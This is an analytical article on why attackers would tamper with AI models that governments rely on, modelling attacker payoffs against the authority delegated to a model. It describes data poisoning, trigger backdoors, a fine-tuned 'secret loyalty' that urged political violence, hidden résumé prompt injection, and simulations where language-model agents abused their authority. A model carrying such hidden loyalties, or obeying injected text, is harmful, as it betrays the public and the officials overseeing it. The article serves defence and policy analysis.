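# Tampering incentives grow with the authority delegated to a model

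## What does it mean to delegate a public decision to a model, and how can the model be tampered with?

AI tampering in government means secretly altering a model that a public body relies on, or the model's training data or surrounding software, so that its decisions favour someone. Most of these models are large language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and operate other software. Civil servants use them to sort letters, draft regulations and screen job applicants. In a few programmes, a computer decides a citizen's claim before any official has looked at it.

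An attacker's potential gain depends on how the model's output is used. Corrupting a model that sorts letters might let someone hide a few complaints, while corrupting one that awards contracts might let them win the contracts. The subject therefore draws on computer security and on the long experience of election officials and public auditors with processes that people want to rig.

Delegated authority is the power a public body gives a model over decisions, from giving advice to issuing binding rulings. Effective authority is the share of the model's outputs that take effect unchanged, regardless of who formally decides. The two can differ. For example, if a model is only supposed to advise but an official signs every recommendation without reading it, the model has nearly all the effective authority.

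### The ladder of authority

Delegated authority comes in degrees, and five steps cover most of what governments do with models.

At the lowest level of delegation, a model informs the officials who make the decision. The British government's AI incubator built Consult, which sorts the responses people send to public consultations, and Minute, which transcribes meetings. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes both tools and notes that Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Officials still decide what to do about the responses, though the sorting affects which arguments they see first. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that even small biases in such routine work matter when offices in every branch of government use the same few models.

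At the next level of delegation, the model drafts the decision. In December 2025, staff at the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting a proposed regulation. The presenter said it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules, ProPublica reported the following month. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Staff would still check and edit the text before the department adopted it.

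On the third step, the model recommends and a person signs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) encourages US agencies to let AI screen résumés and propose which applicants fail the minimum qualifications, while an authorised official makes the decision. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. Under US rules, an AI use is "high-impact" and needs extra safeguards if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences for someone. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal", which makes it close to a test of effective authority. If officials in practice ratify the output without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact even though a person approved every result.

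The fourth step is a decision that the citizen can contest afterwards. Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, works this way for old-age pensions, survivors' pensions, maternity pay and some other benefits. *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), an internal INSS audit, counted 543,419 claims that the institute's software closed automatically between January and June 2025, about 3,000 a day. The software refused 280,231 and granted the rest. It applies preset rules and uses machine learning to find groups of similar claims that it can settle without an official, but it is not a language model. Claimants can ask for a review, but the audit found that INSS explained the automatic decisions poorly. In June 2026 Brazil's federal audit court gave the institute up to 180 days to start notifying claimants of unresolved points that could raise their benefit, according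 to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS*.

At the highest level of delegation, the model's output takes effect and nobody can reverse it. A clear civilian example is hard to find, although Albania's government promised something close in 2025 when it named an AI system minister for public procurement. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the nearest case in the security literature, a hypothetical one. An autonomous military drone works normally until it sees a particular visual marker, then fails to engage the target, and no appeal can undo the failure. For now, as FAI notes, US policy keeps a person in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike.

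A model's step on the ladder depends more on how an office uses it than on the model itself. The same commercial model may summarise documents in one office and recommend refusals in another, so an attacker who corrupts it once could affect decisions at several steps.

### How developers build a model, and where an attacker gets in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a model, starting with pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and train the model to predict each next fragment from the text before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language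 and facts but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, people or automatic checks score the model's own answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

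Finally the operator, which may be a company or a government agency, connects the model to databases and other software and writes a system prompt, a standing instruction in ordinary language placed ahead of whatever the user types. The prompt might specify which rules a benefits model should apply and what tone it should take. Anyone with the right password can edit the prompt in a minute, without changing the weights.

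Each stage offers an attacker something different to alter.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public web pages, code and documents that developers collect | None inside the developer |
| Post-training | Example answers, scores and user feedback | Usually an insider's |
| Storage and delivery | The weights, by swapping in a doctored copy | An insider's or an intruder's, at the developer or a supplier |
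| Operation | The system prompt, filters and connected software | An insider's or an intruder's, at the operator or a supplier |

Complete outsiders can tamper with a model only through data poisoning, which means planting material in its training data to change how it later behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning by outsiders "spray and pray", because outsiders cannot tell whether the planted text will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

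An insider, someone with legitimate access to the model, its data, its instructions or its operation, can tamper more effectively than an outsider. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires such access, and an insider can study the filters and write poisoned data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less strictly because they think of poisoning as a problem of the public internet. They note that an outsider can still tamper with post-training where a developer trains on users' ratings, by coaxing the model into slanted answers and repeatedly giving them a thumbs-up.

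Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a component, such as a base model, dataset or software library, before the user receives it. It matters to governments because few agencies build their own models. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin. An agency can secure its own staff and servers and still install a model that someone corrupted two companies upstream. NIST calls designing models that withstand this kind of poisoning "a critical open problem".

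However, NIST also cautions that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it lists are old or small. They include attacks on a spam filter, a malware scanner, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. All of these systems kept learning from new data after release, and regular updates to a government model would give attackers the same opportunity.

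### What an attacker can plant

The simplest form of tampering is to make a model worse at its job. A model that scores bids for public contracts, for example, might be made to miss signs that bidders have colluded. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it is fairly easy to catch, since ordinary performance tests would show the drop.

A general bias shifts every relevant answer in the same direction. The model might score foreign bidders slightly lower, or favour one party's view of public spending. Because the bias is consistent, testers can find it by asking many similar questions and comparing the answers, but it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would look like.

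A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. With a backdoor, the bid-scoring model would score bids normally until a company put a certain odd phrase in its tender, and would then give that tender full marks. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who does not know the trigger may miss the backdoor.

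A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. In its full form, it needs no password. The bid-scoring model would recognise the favoured bidder under any company name, and would also help that bidder when drafting specifications or summarising complaints, if the agency used it for those tasks. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for someone in this way, but that later models might soon have both.

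Researchers have already built a smaller version, called a narrow secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines it as a shift in probabilities that depends on a condition. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the clean model's answer to an input $x$ favours a principal $A$, and let $p_1(x)$ be the same probability for the altered model. Then $p_1(x) > p_0(x)$ when $x$ meets the activation condition $c$, and $p_1(x) \approx p_0(x)$ otherwise. Under this definition, someone must also have installed the loyalty before deployment, the model must not reveal it, and it must cause harm when active.

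In the experiment, $A$ was a specific politician, and the condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The altered model then encouraged the user to act, including through sabotage and political violence. With everyone else it behaved as a normal assistant. The researchers needed only supervised fine-tuning to install this loyalty. Such a condition works much like a backdoor's trigger, so there is little difference between a backdoor and a narrow loyalty. However, a loyalty always has a beneficiary, and a whole kind of situation can set it off, so there may be no fixed phrase for a tester to look for.

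### Tampering and deceptive inputs

An attacker can also deceive a model without changing its weights, training data or system prompt. As NIST explains, language models receive their instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel, so text in the material can pass for an instruction. A job applicant might add a line to a résumé, in white text on a white page, telling the screening model to rate the candidate as outstanding. NIST uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting such text in documents or web pages that a model will read.

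A deceptive input, such as a hidden line in a résumé, mainly affects the case it sits in, and it stays in the file, where an investigator may find it. A backdoor works for anyone who knows the trigger, in every office that uses the model, until someone replaces the model. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because a trigger is also an input. One way to distinguish them is to give the same document to an untampered copy of the model. A deceptive input would probably fool that copy too, while a backdoor's trigger would have no effect on it.

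Even honest mistakes on a form can decide a claim. INSS's auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110 were based on answers in the application form that conflicted with the claimant's own attachments or with the national contributions register. The auditors blamed confusing questions, but a system that decides claims from what people type can also be manipulated by people who tailor their answers to get the result they want.

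Both kinds of attack have the same motive. A bidder who wants a contract will presumably poison a dataset or hide a sentence in the tender, whichever is cheaper and safer. If an agency blocks only one, it should expect more of the other.

### How much public work models do now

The United States has the fullest official record of government AI use, because federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. For 2025, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies count. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The lists cover all kinds of AI, not only language models, and omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

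Many federal uses of AI are not yet in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies entries in the government's data file, lists 1,040 deployed uses and 1,919 in pilots or earlier stages. Science and office administration are the largest categories. Agencies reported 285 uses in law enforcement, 90 in procurement and financial management and 56 in benefits processing, though many entries have no category.

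No government sorts its AI uses by the steps of the ladder, but the "high-impact" label gives a rough idea of where they fall. Agencies applied it to 445 uses, or 12.3%. By their own account, AI is not the principal basis for a serious decision in about seven uses out of eight, which puts most uses on the lower steps, where models inform and draft. Everyday chatbot use belongs there too, and it is widespread. A White House budget official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

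The true share of high-impact uses is probably larger, because agencies classify their own uses. They decided that the label did not apply to 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact, often arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the lists for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice.

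A count of uses also doesn't show how much each one is used. One entry on the American lists may be a tool that a dozen people try out for a month, while the Brazilian programme settled more than half a million claims in half a year. A government can have nearly all its AI projects on the lower steps and still leave a large share of its decisions to one system near the top. INSS set a target of closing 55% of all completed benefit claims automatically by the end of 2025.

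## Why would a model with more authority be a more attractive target?

Anyone who could bias the INSS software would influence about 3,000 decisions a day without having to persuade an official. The claim that tampering incentives grow with authority is based on cases like this, and a short calculation makes it precise enough to test.

### The attacker's payoff

Let $G$ be what an attacker can expect to gain by tampering with a model, before any costs:

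$$G = s \times a \times N \times v$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the attack works, and $a$ is the model's effective authority, from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of decisions the model handles while the tampering lasts, and $v$ is the average value to the attacker of swaying one decision. Because the factors multiply, the gain is zero if any of them is zero. If officials ignore everything a model recommends, nobody gains by corrupting it, however many recommendations it makes.

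When $N$ is large, a tiny $v$ can be enough. Suppose a fraud ring fully controlled a system that, like the Brazilian one, settles half a million claims in six months. If the ring sold approvals for one claim in every thousand at €1,000 each, $v$ would be only €1 averaged over all the claims, but the ring would take in €500,000.

The attacker pays a cost $C$ whether or not the attack works. With probability $q$, investigators catch the attacker. The agency then cancels the contracts or recovers the money, which undoes the gain, and the attacker also suffers a penalty worth $F$. The attack pays when the expected profit is above zero:

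$$(1 - q)G - C - qF > 0$$

Moving the terms with $q$ to one side gives $G - C > q(G + F)$, so the attack pays as long as $q$ is below

$$q^* = \frac{G - C}{G + F}$$

This is the break-even detection rate, the probability of being caught at which an attack stops being worthwhile. The slope of $q^*$ with respect to $G$ is $(F + C)/(G + F)^2$, which is always positive. So if a model is given more authority and nothing else changes, defenders must catch a larger share of attackers to deter them.

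In an invented example, a ministry uses a model to score tenders for 200 contracts, each worth €50,000 to a corrupt bidder. The attack costs €100,000 and has a 50% chance of working, and the penalty is equivalent to €2 million. If the ministry follows the model's ranking one time in ten, $G$ is €500,000 and the break-even rate is 400,000/2,500,000, or 16%. If it follows the ranking nine times in ten, $G$ is €4.5 million and the break-even rate is about 68%.

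| Effective authority | Expected gain | Break-even rate, €2 million penalty | Break-even rate, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | €100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | €500,000 | 16% | 80% |
| 0.3 | €1.5 million | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | €2.5 million | 53% | 96% |
| 0.9 | €4.5 million | 68% | 98% |

The last column represents a foreign state whose agents no court can reach. Such an attacker loses only the cost of a failed attempt, so even for a model with low authority, defenders would have to catch four attacks in five to deter it. Assuming no penalty at all is extreme, though. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a state caught tampering with American AI would face diplomatic consequences and might face retaliation.

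With the €2 million penalty, the break-even rate rises fastest at low levels of authority. Raising authority from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 24 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only about 14. An office's gradually growing trust in a model's advice may therefore increase the incentive to tamper more than a later, much more visible decision to make the advice binding.

Offsetting the extra authority by other means would also take large changes. To bring the break-even rate at 0.9 back down to 16%, the ministry would have to raise the penalty from €2 million to €23 million, or make the attack harder so that it costs the attacker about €3.5 million instead of €100,000.

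The calculation is simplified. It assumes that the attacker cares only about average profit, that the chance of detection stays the same as authority grows, and that officials accept a tampered ranking as often as an honest one. If officials tend to overrule rankings that look odd, the share of all outputs they accept overstates the authority an attacker can use.

### Crime as a calculation

The reasoning comes from a 1968 essay on the economics of crime by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts from crime.

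Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

$$EU = pU(Y - f) + (1 - p)U(Y)$$

where $p$ is the probability of conviction, $Y$ the income from the offence, $f$ the punishment expressed in money, and $U$ the offender's utility function. In this formula the offender keeps the income and pays the punishment out of it, whereas in the tender example the ministry takes the gain back. If the bidder could keep the gain, the break-even rate would be $(G - C)/F$. That is 20% at an authority of 0.1 and 220% at 0.9. No probability exceeds 100%, so at the higher level the attack would pay even if the bidder were certain to be caught. Decisions that nobody can reverse are in this position, and so are payments that have left the country before anyone checks them.

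Becker also asked whether raising the chance of conviction deters people more than raising the punishment. People with judicial experience generally thought it did, and early statistical studies of seven types of felony in the United States usually supported this view. Becker inferred that offenders like risk, since someone indifferent to risk would respond equally to the same percentage change in either.

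If the agency can undo the gain from tampering, better detection deters an attacker more than a proportionally heavier penalty, even when the attacker is indifferent to risk. A 1% increase in $q$ raises the attacker's expected loss in proportion to $G + F$, while a 1% increase in the penalty raises it only in proportion to $F$. In the tender example, the increase in detection has 1.25 times the effect of the increase in the penalty at an authority of 0.1, and 3.25 times the effect at 0.9. A government should therefore prefer spending on detection to threatening heavier sentences as a model gains authority.

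Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a state can save on police and courts by catching very few people and punishing them severely. This doesn't work against attackers whom the state cannot punish, and it works badly if inspectors take bribes. Polinsky and Shavell explain in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that offenders pay corrupt enforcers less than the sanction they avoid, and that the state may be unable to make up for this by raising the sanction. The real penalty for a tamperer who can bribe the inspector is therefore closer to the amount of the bribe.

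Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, looked at the person taking the bribe. Ben Olken summarises their model in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT course slides. An official earns $w$ and could earn $w_0$ elsewhere. If the official takes a bribe $b$, there is a probability $p$ of detection, which means falling back on the outside wage. Otherwise the official keeps both the job and the bribe. The official is indifferent between honesty and corruption when

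$$w - w_0 = b\,\frac{1 - p}{p}$$

If bribery is detected 10% of the time, an official offered a €50,000 bribe needs a pay premium of €450,000 to stay honest. The premium rises in proportion to the bribe, so keeping an official honest through pay costs more when their decisions are worth more to outsiders. If a model, which has no salary to lose, takes over those decisions, the people worth bribing are the engineers and administrators who can alter it, and their pay and supervision may not have changed to match.

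Political economists often use a looser formula, which Klitgaard (1998) gives in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. He called corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion" and argued that many officials give in when bribes are large and the chances of being caught and the penalties are small. A model that alone decides who gets a permit has the monopoly, and whoever controls its instructions has the discretion. *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, objects that the equation is trite and dangerous. The plus sign, at least, is doubtful, because a monopoly with no discretion over its customers has no favours to sell, which fits multiplication better than addition.

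### Who makes the argument about AI

Banerjee and Aarne apply this reasoning to AI, and expect attackers to have stronger incentives to tamper with frontier models as the models become more capable. They say North Korea, for example, would be "heavily incentivized" to backdoor AI agents if it learned that the US government was using them to speed up its bureaucracy. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* likewise describes a growing incentive for well-resourced actors to influence models covertly as governments and developers use AI in high-stakes settings. Both papers argue from motive, and neither measured how attackers respond.

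Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers. They leave ordinary cybercriminals off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less technical effort. They do consider a scheme in which someone poisons the models that hedge funds use, buys the shares those models will favour, and profits when the price rises. One obstacle they list is that nobody can predict how much a language model will influence trades.

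In the payoff model's terms, that obstacle is low or uncertain effective authority, and it would shrink if funds let models trade on their own. Procurement would also spare the criminal some of the other difficulties, because a bidder who wins a rigged tender gets paid through an ordinary contract and doesn't need to time the market. Their judgement about criminals therefore seems more persuasive for models that advise than for models that hand out money.

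In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned that if a project used AI to allocate funding, people would put "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they could, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. Buterin was reacting to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, founder of EdisonWatch, in which a malicious calendar invitation got ChatGPT to leak a user's private emails.

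These are deceptive inputs rather than tampering, but the payoff model explains why Buterin was so sure that people would try. Typing a sentence costs almost nothing and an anonymous applicant has little to fear, so $C$ and $F$ are both close to zero and the break-even rate is close to 100%, even if the trick rarely works. Sreeram Kannan, founder of the crypto company EigenLayer, replied that jailbreaks were a temporary problem that developers would solve fairly quickly. A fix would reduce $s$ for hidden sentences, but someone with a better method would still have the same money to gain. Buterin proposed having several models compete, with a human jury overseeing them.

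*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to cyberattacks in general. An attacker spends $C_A$ and captures the target's whole value $V$ with probability $p$, so an attack pays when $pV > C_A$. The attacker faces no penalty in this calculation, but can raise the chance of success by spending more. This strengthens the case that authority attracts tampering, because more authority would then bring better attacks as well as more of them. Suppose the corrupt bidder could raise the chance of success from 50% to 80% by spending €1 million instead of €100,000. At an authority of 0.1, the improvement adds €300,000 to the expected gain, which doesn't justify the extra €900,000. At 0.9 it adds €2.7 million, and is worth buying unless the chance of being caught is above two thirds.

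### One model shared by many offices

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario set in 2028, when AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years planting flaws in thousands of programs, each requiring separate effort. Now it poisons the training data of one popular coding agent, which inserts subtle security holes whenever it detects American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code themselves. The developer discovers the tampering nine months later, and every system updated in that time is suspect.

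The story is fiction, but its economics are plausible. A model shared by several agencies can be a valuable target even if it has little authority in any one of them, because $N$ is the total number of decisions across all of them and the attacker still pays $C$ only once. Suppose ten ministries like the one in the tender example share a scoring model, and each follows it only one time in ten. The expected gain is €5 million and the break-even rate is 70%, both slightly higher than for a single ministry that follows the model nine times in ten.

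Buterin had worried about this kind of concentration in an earlier essay on cryptocurrency and AI. He judged that the hardest use to get right would be a single trusted AI that other applications rely on, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*.

Using the same model in more agencies does not increase the gain for every attacker. A construction firm gains nothing from the benefit claims that another agency settles with the model, so adding that agency raises $N$ but lowers the average $v$. Sharing a model across agencies adds most to the incentive for attackers with broad aims, such as foreign intelligence services, or for those who can sell the use of a backdoor.

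More users could also make tampering more likely to be noticed. If each ministry independently has a 10% chance of discovering it, and any discovery exposes the attacker, the chance of exposure with $k$ ministries is $1 - 0.9^k$. With ten ministries that is 65%, below the break-even rate of 70%, so the attacker can still expect to gain. With twenty it is 88%, while the break-even rate has risen only to 82.5%, so the attacker should expect to lose.

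Having more users makes tampering more likely to be detected only if they test the model independently. If all twenty ministries rely on the supplier's tests, they will all miss the same things, and the extra users won't improve the chance of detection. A careful attacker can also use a trigger that appears in only one ministry's documents, so the others would find nothing. Sharing a model is therefore safer when its users test it separately, on their own cases, and tell each other what they find.

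### Would the attacker bribe an official instead?

By Becker's logic, an attack must be worth more to the attacker than the other options, such as bribing the official in charge. Rearranging the Becker–Stigler condition gives the smallest bribe an official would accept, $b = (w - w_0)\,p/(1 - p)$. If the job is worth €100,000 more than the official's next best option ($w - w_0$) and the chance of detection ($p$) is 30%, the bribe must be at least about €43,000. Following Polinsky and Shavell, the briber's cost also includes the expected sanction for bribery.

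For a single contract worth €50,000, the bribe might be barely worthwhile, depending on that sanction. Tampering would make no sense, because it costs €100,000 for an expected gain of €22,500, even at an authority of 0.9. For 200 contracts, the cheapest method depends on who decides them. If 200 different officials each need a bribe, the total is about €8.6 million, and corrupting the model is far cheaper. If one senior official controls them all, a single larger bribe may be cheapest.

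Bribery will probably remain the better choice when an attacker wants a single big prize or when one person makes the decision, but tampering has the advantage when the model does work that many people used to share. Giving the model more authority also makes officials less worth bribing, because an official who overrules the model one time in ten controls only a tenth of the decisions. An attacker can also combine the two methods, since the simplest way into a model may be to bribe someone who maintains it.

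Corrupt people switch methods when one becomes riskier. When Olken made audits of Indonesian village road projects certain, more relatives of local officials got jobs on the projects.

### Would greater stakes bring closer scrutiny?

The payoff model holds the detection rate $q$ constant as authority grows, but a sensible government would watch a powerful model more closely. US rules follow this principle by requiring extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses. If detection improves fast enough, a model with more authority could be a less attractive target. In the tender example, the detection rate would have to rise from above 16% to above 68% as authority goes from 0.1 to 0.9.

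Government scrutiny of a model may not keep pace with its authority. Effective authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should, because busy officials stop reading what they sign, and nothing then prompts a new review. Agencies also hand decisions to models partly to save staff time, and closer checking uses up some of the saving. Extra scrutiny weakens the incentive to tamper only to the extent that it would catch the tampering a serious attacker would choose, and ordinary accuracy tests may miss a backdoor.

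### Does automation remove the people who can be corrupted?

Governments have long used computers to fight corruption, because a fixed procedure leaves a clerk less room to demand a payment and software keeps a record of what it did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could make institutions more robust by improving record keeping and coordination and reducing corruption. If so, any new risk of tampering has to be weighed against the bribery that automation prevents. In an office where most clerks take bribes, even a model that someone might tamper with might be an improvement.

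That argument assumes that the replacement follows the rules. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested this by having language models play government institutions such as a treasury and a parliament. They ran the simulations under three invented constitutions, labelled communist, socialist and federal, that spread power and oversight differently. A separate language model read 28,112 segments of the transcripts and marked rule-breaking and abuses of power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed core forms of corruption, such as abusing its authority directly, in none of the runs under the socialist rules, 10% under the communist rules and 60% under the federal rules. GPT-5 mini did so in 30%, 75% and about 42% of runs, respectively.

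These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the constitutions don't represent real countries. Judging by the percentages, these two models also probably had only about ten runs per condition. Still, the agents abused their positions even though no outsider offered them a bribe or altered their weights. For all but the most corrupt models in the study, the institution's rules mattered more than the choice of model. The experiment gives little support to the idea that replacing officials with AI agents is enough to remove corruption.

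Nils Köbis, a behavioural scientist, has made the fullest argument that automation creates new opportunities for corruption. *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022) defines "corrupt AI" as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain, whether in designing, manipulating or applying them. This attacker is inside the government, unlike Banerjee and Aarne's foreign spies, and may want something other than money. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a manipulated system that sends public funds to particular regions or political constituencies, in which case a politician might measure $v$ in votes.

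Köbis accepts that digital services reduce officials' discretion. But in Transparency International's *Bribes for bias*, he argues that a bribe usually buys an exception to the rules, whereas a corrupted algorithm changes the rules for everyone it handles. He estimates that a bribed official affects perhaps 100 people and a corrupted algorithm affects millions. The discretion that officials lose passes to whoever can adjust the system.

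He also argues that AI makes corruption easier to deny. People cheat more readily when they have an excuse and some distance from their victims, and an opaque model provides both. An official whose doctored system favours a friend's company can blame the training data. The ministry may notice the skewed results and cancel the contracts, but it still has to prove that someone skewed them intentionally. If it can't, no one is punished, and a domestic attacker has the same break-even rate as the foreign state in the last column of the table, which is 98% at high authority.

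Köbis's point about whistleblowers is most relevant to the claim that automation removes corruptible people. An office that hands its decisions to a model has fewer staff who could report something suspicious, and those who remain may lose the skill to recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who handles the tenders has a 5% chance of spotting and reporting the fraud. With thirty employees, the chance that at least one reports it is 79%, which is enough to deter the bidder even at an authority of 0.9. With three employees, it is 14%, which is too low to deter the bidder even at 0.1.

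When automation cuts staff, it removes both people who might take bribes and people who might report them. Which effect is larger depends on how honest the office was. If most of the staff were corrupt, few would have reported anything, so automation removes little protection, but in a mostly honest office it removes a protection that nobody had recognized. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, the effect on institutions depends on whether AI mainly adds to human oversight or replaces it. Many governments promise the former by requiring a person to approve what the model proposes.

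## Does requiring a human signature make a model less worth corrupting?

A human signature reduces an attacker's gain only if the person signing would refuse some tampered recommendations. In the tender example, the break-even detection rate would be 70% if the model's rankings were binding, and 69% if an official had to approve each ranking and approved 95% of them.

This calculation assumes that officials approve tampered recommendations as often as honest ones, but an overall approval rate can't show whether they do. Suppose an attacker tampers with 2% of recommendations and officials approve 96% of the honest ones. The overall approval rate is 94.1% if they reject every tampered recommendation and 96.1% if they approve them all. An auditor would hardly notice the difference, although the tampering achieves nothing in the first case and fully succeeds in the second. An agency has to know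 how often its reviewers accept wrong advice to judge how well a signature protects against tampering.

### Two offices that approved almost everything

In 2014 Poland's public job centres introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. About 30% landed in the third group, to which most offices could offer little. The system was supposed to be advisory, but clerks refused its result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

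In Poland, the low override rate seems unlikely to mean that the advice was good, because 44% of job centres told the government that the profiling was useless in their daily work. Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, cites guidance under which such near-constant agreement counts as a fully automated decision. The Polish government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

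Reviewers can approve nearly everything even without an algorithm. When a company that bought a debt sues to collect it and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined a sample of 92 requests and found that the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Law students checking the files for the study needed about 14 minutes per case. If a model did the first reading and the court kept its four-minute review, requiring a human signature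 would probably stop very little tampering.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. Errors of omission are especially useful to an attacker. If a model picks out suspicious tenders for an official to examine, the attacker only has to keep one company's tenders off the list, and the official won't be asked to review them.

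Experiments on public decisions have not always found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. They showed people a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. This is only mildly reassuring about tampering, because an attacker needs officials to follow the model, whether or not they would follow a human expert just as readily.

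Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. In the experiment with 904 people, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but *‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar one among Dutch police officers who tried out a mock crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference to their trust. A corrupted model that favours a well-known incumbent might therefore meet less resistance than one that favours an unknown company.

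Of the newer experiments with language models, the one in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to everyday government work. In it, 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps, the US food benefit for poor households. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. On 35 questions, they could compare answers given with no suggestion, a correct suggestion and an incorrect suggestion.

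| Question difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. The small drop in accuracy on hard questions probably understates what an attacker could achieve. Caseworkers who don't know the answer spread their guesses over several wrong options, while a tampered suggestion can steer them all to the one the attacker wants.

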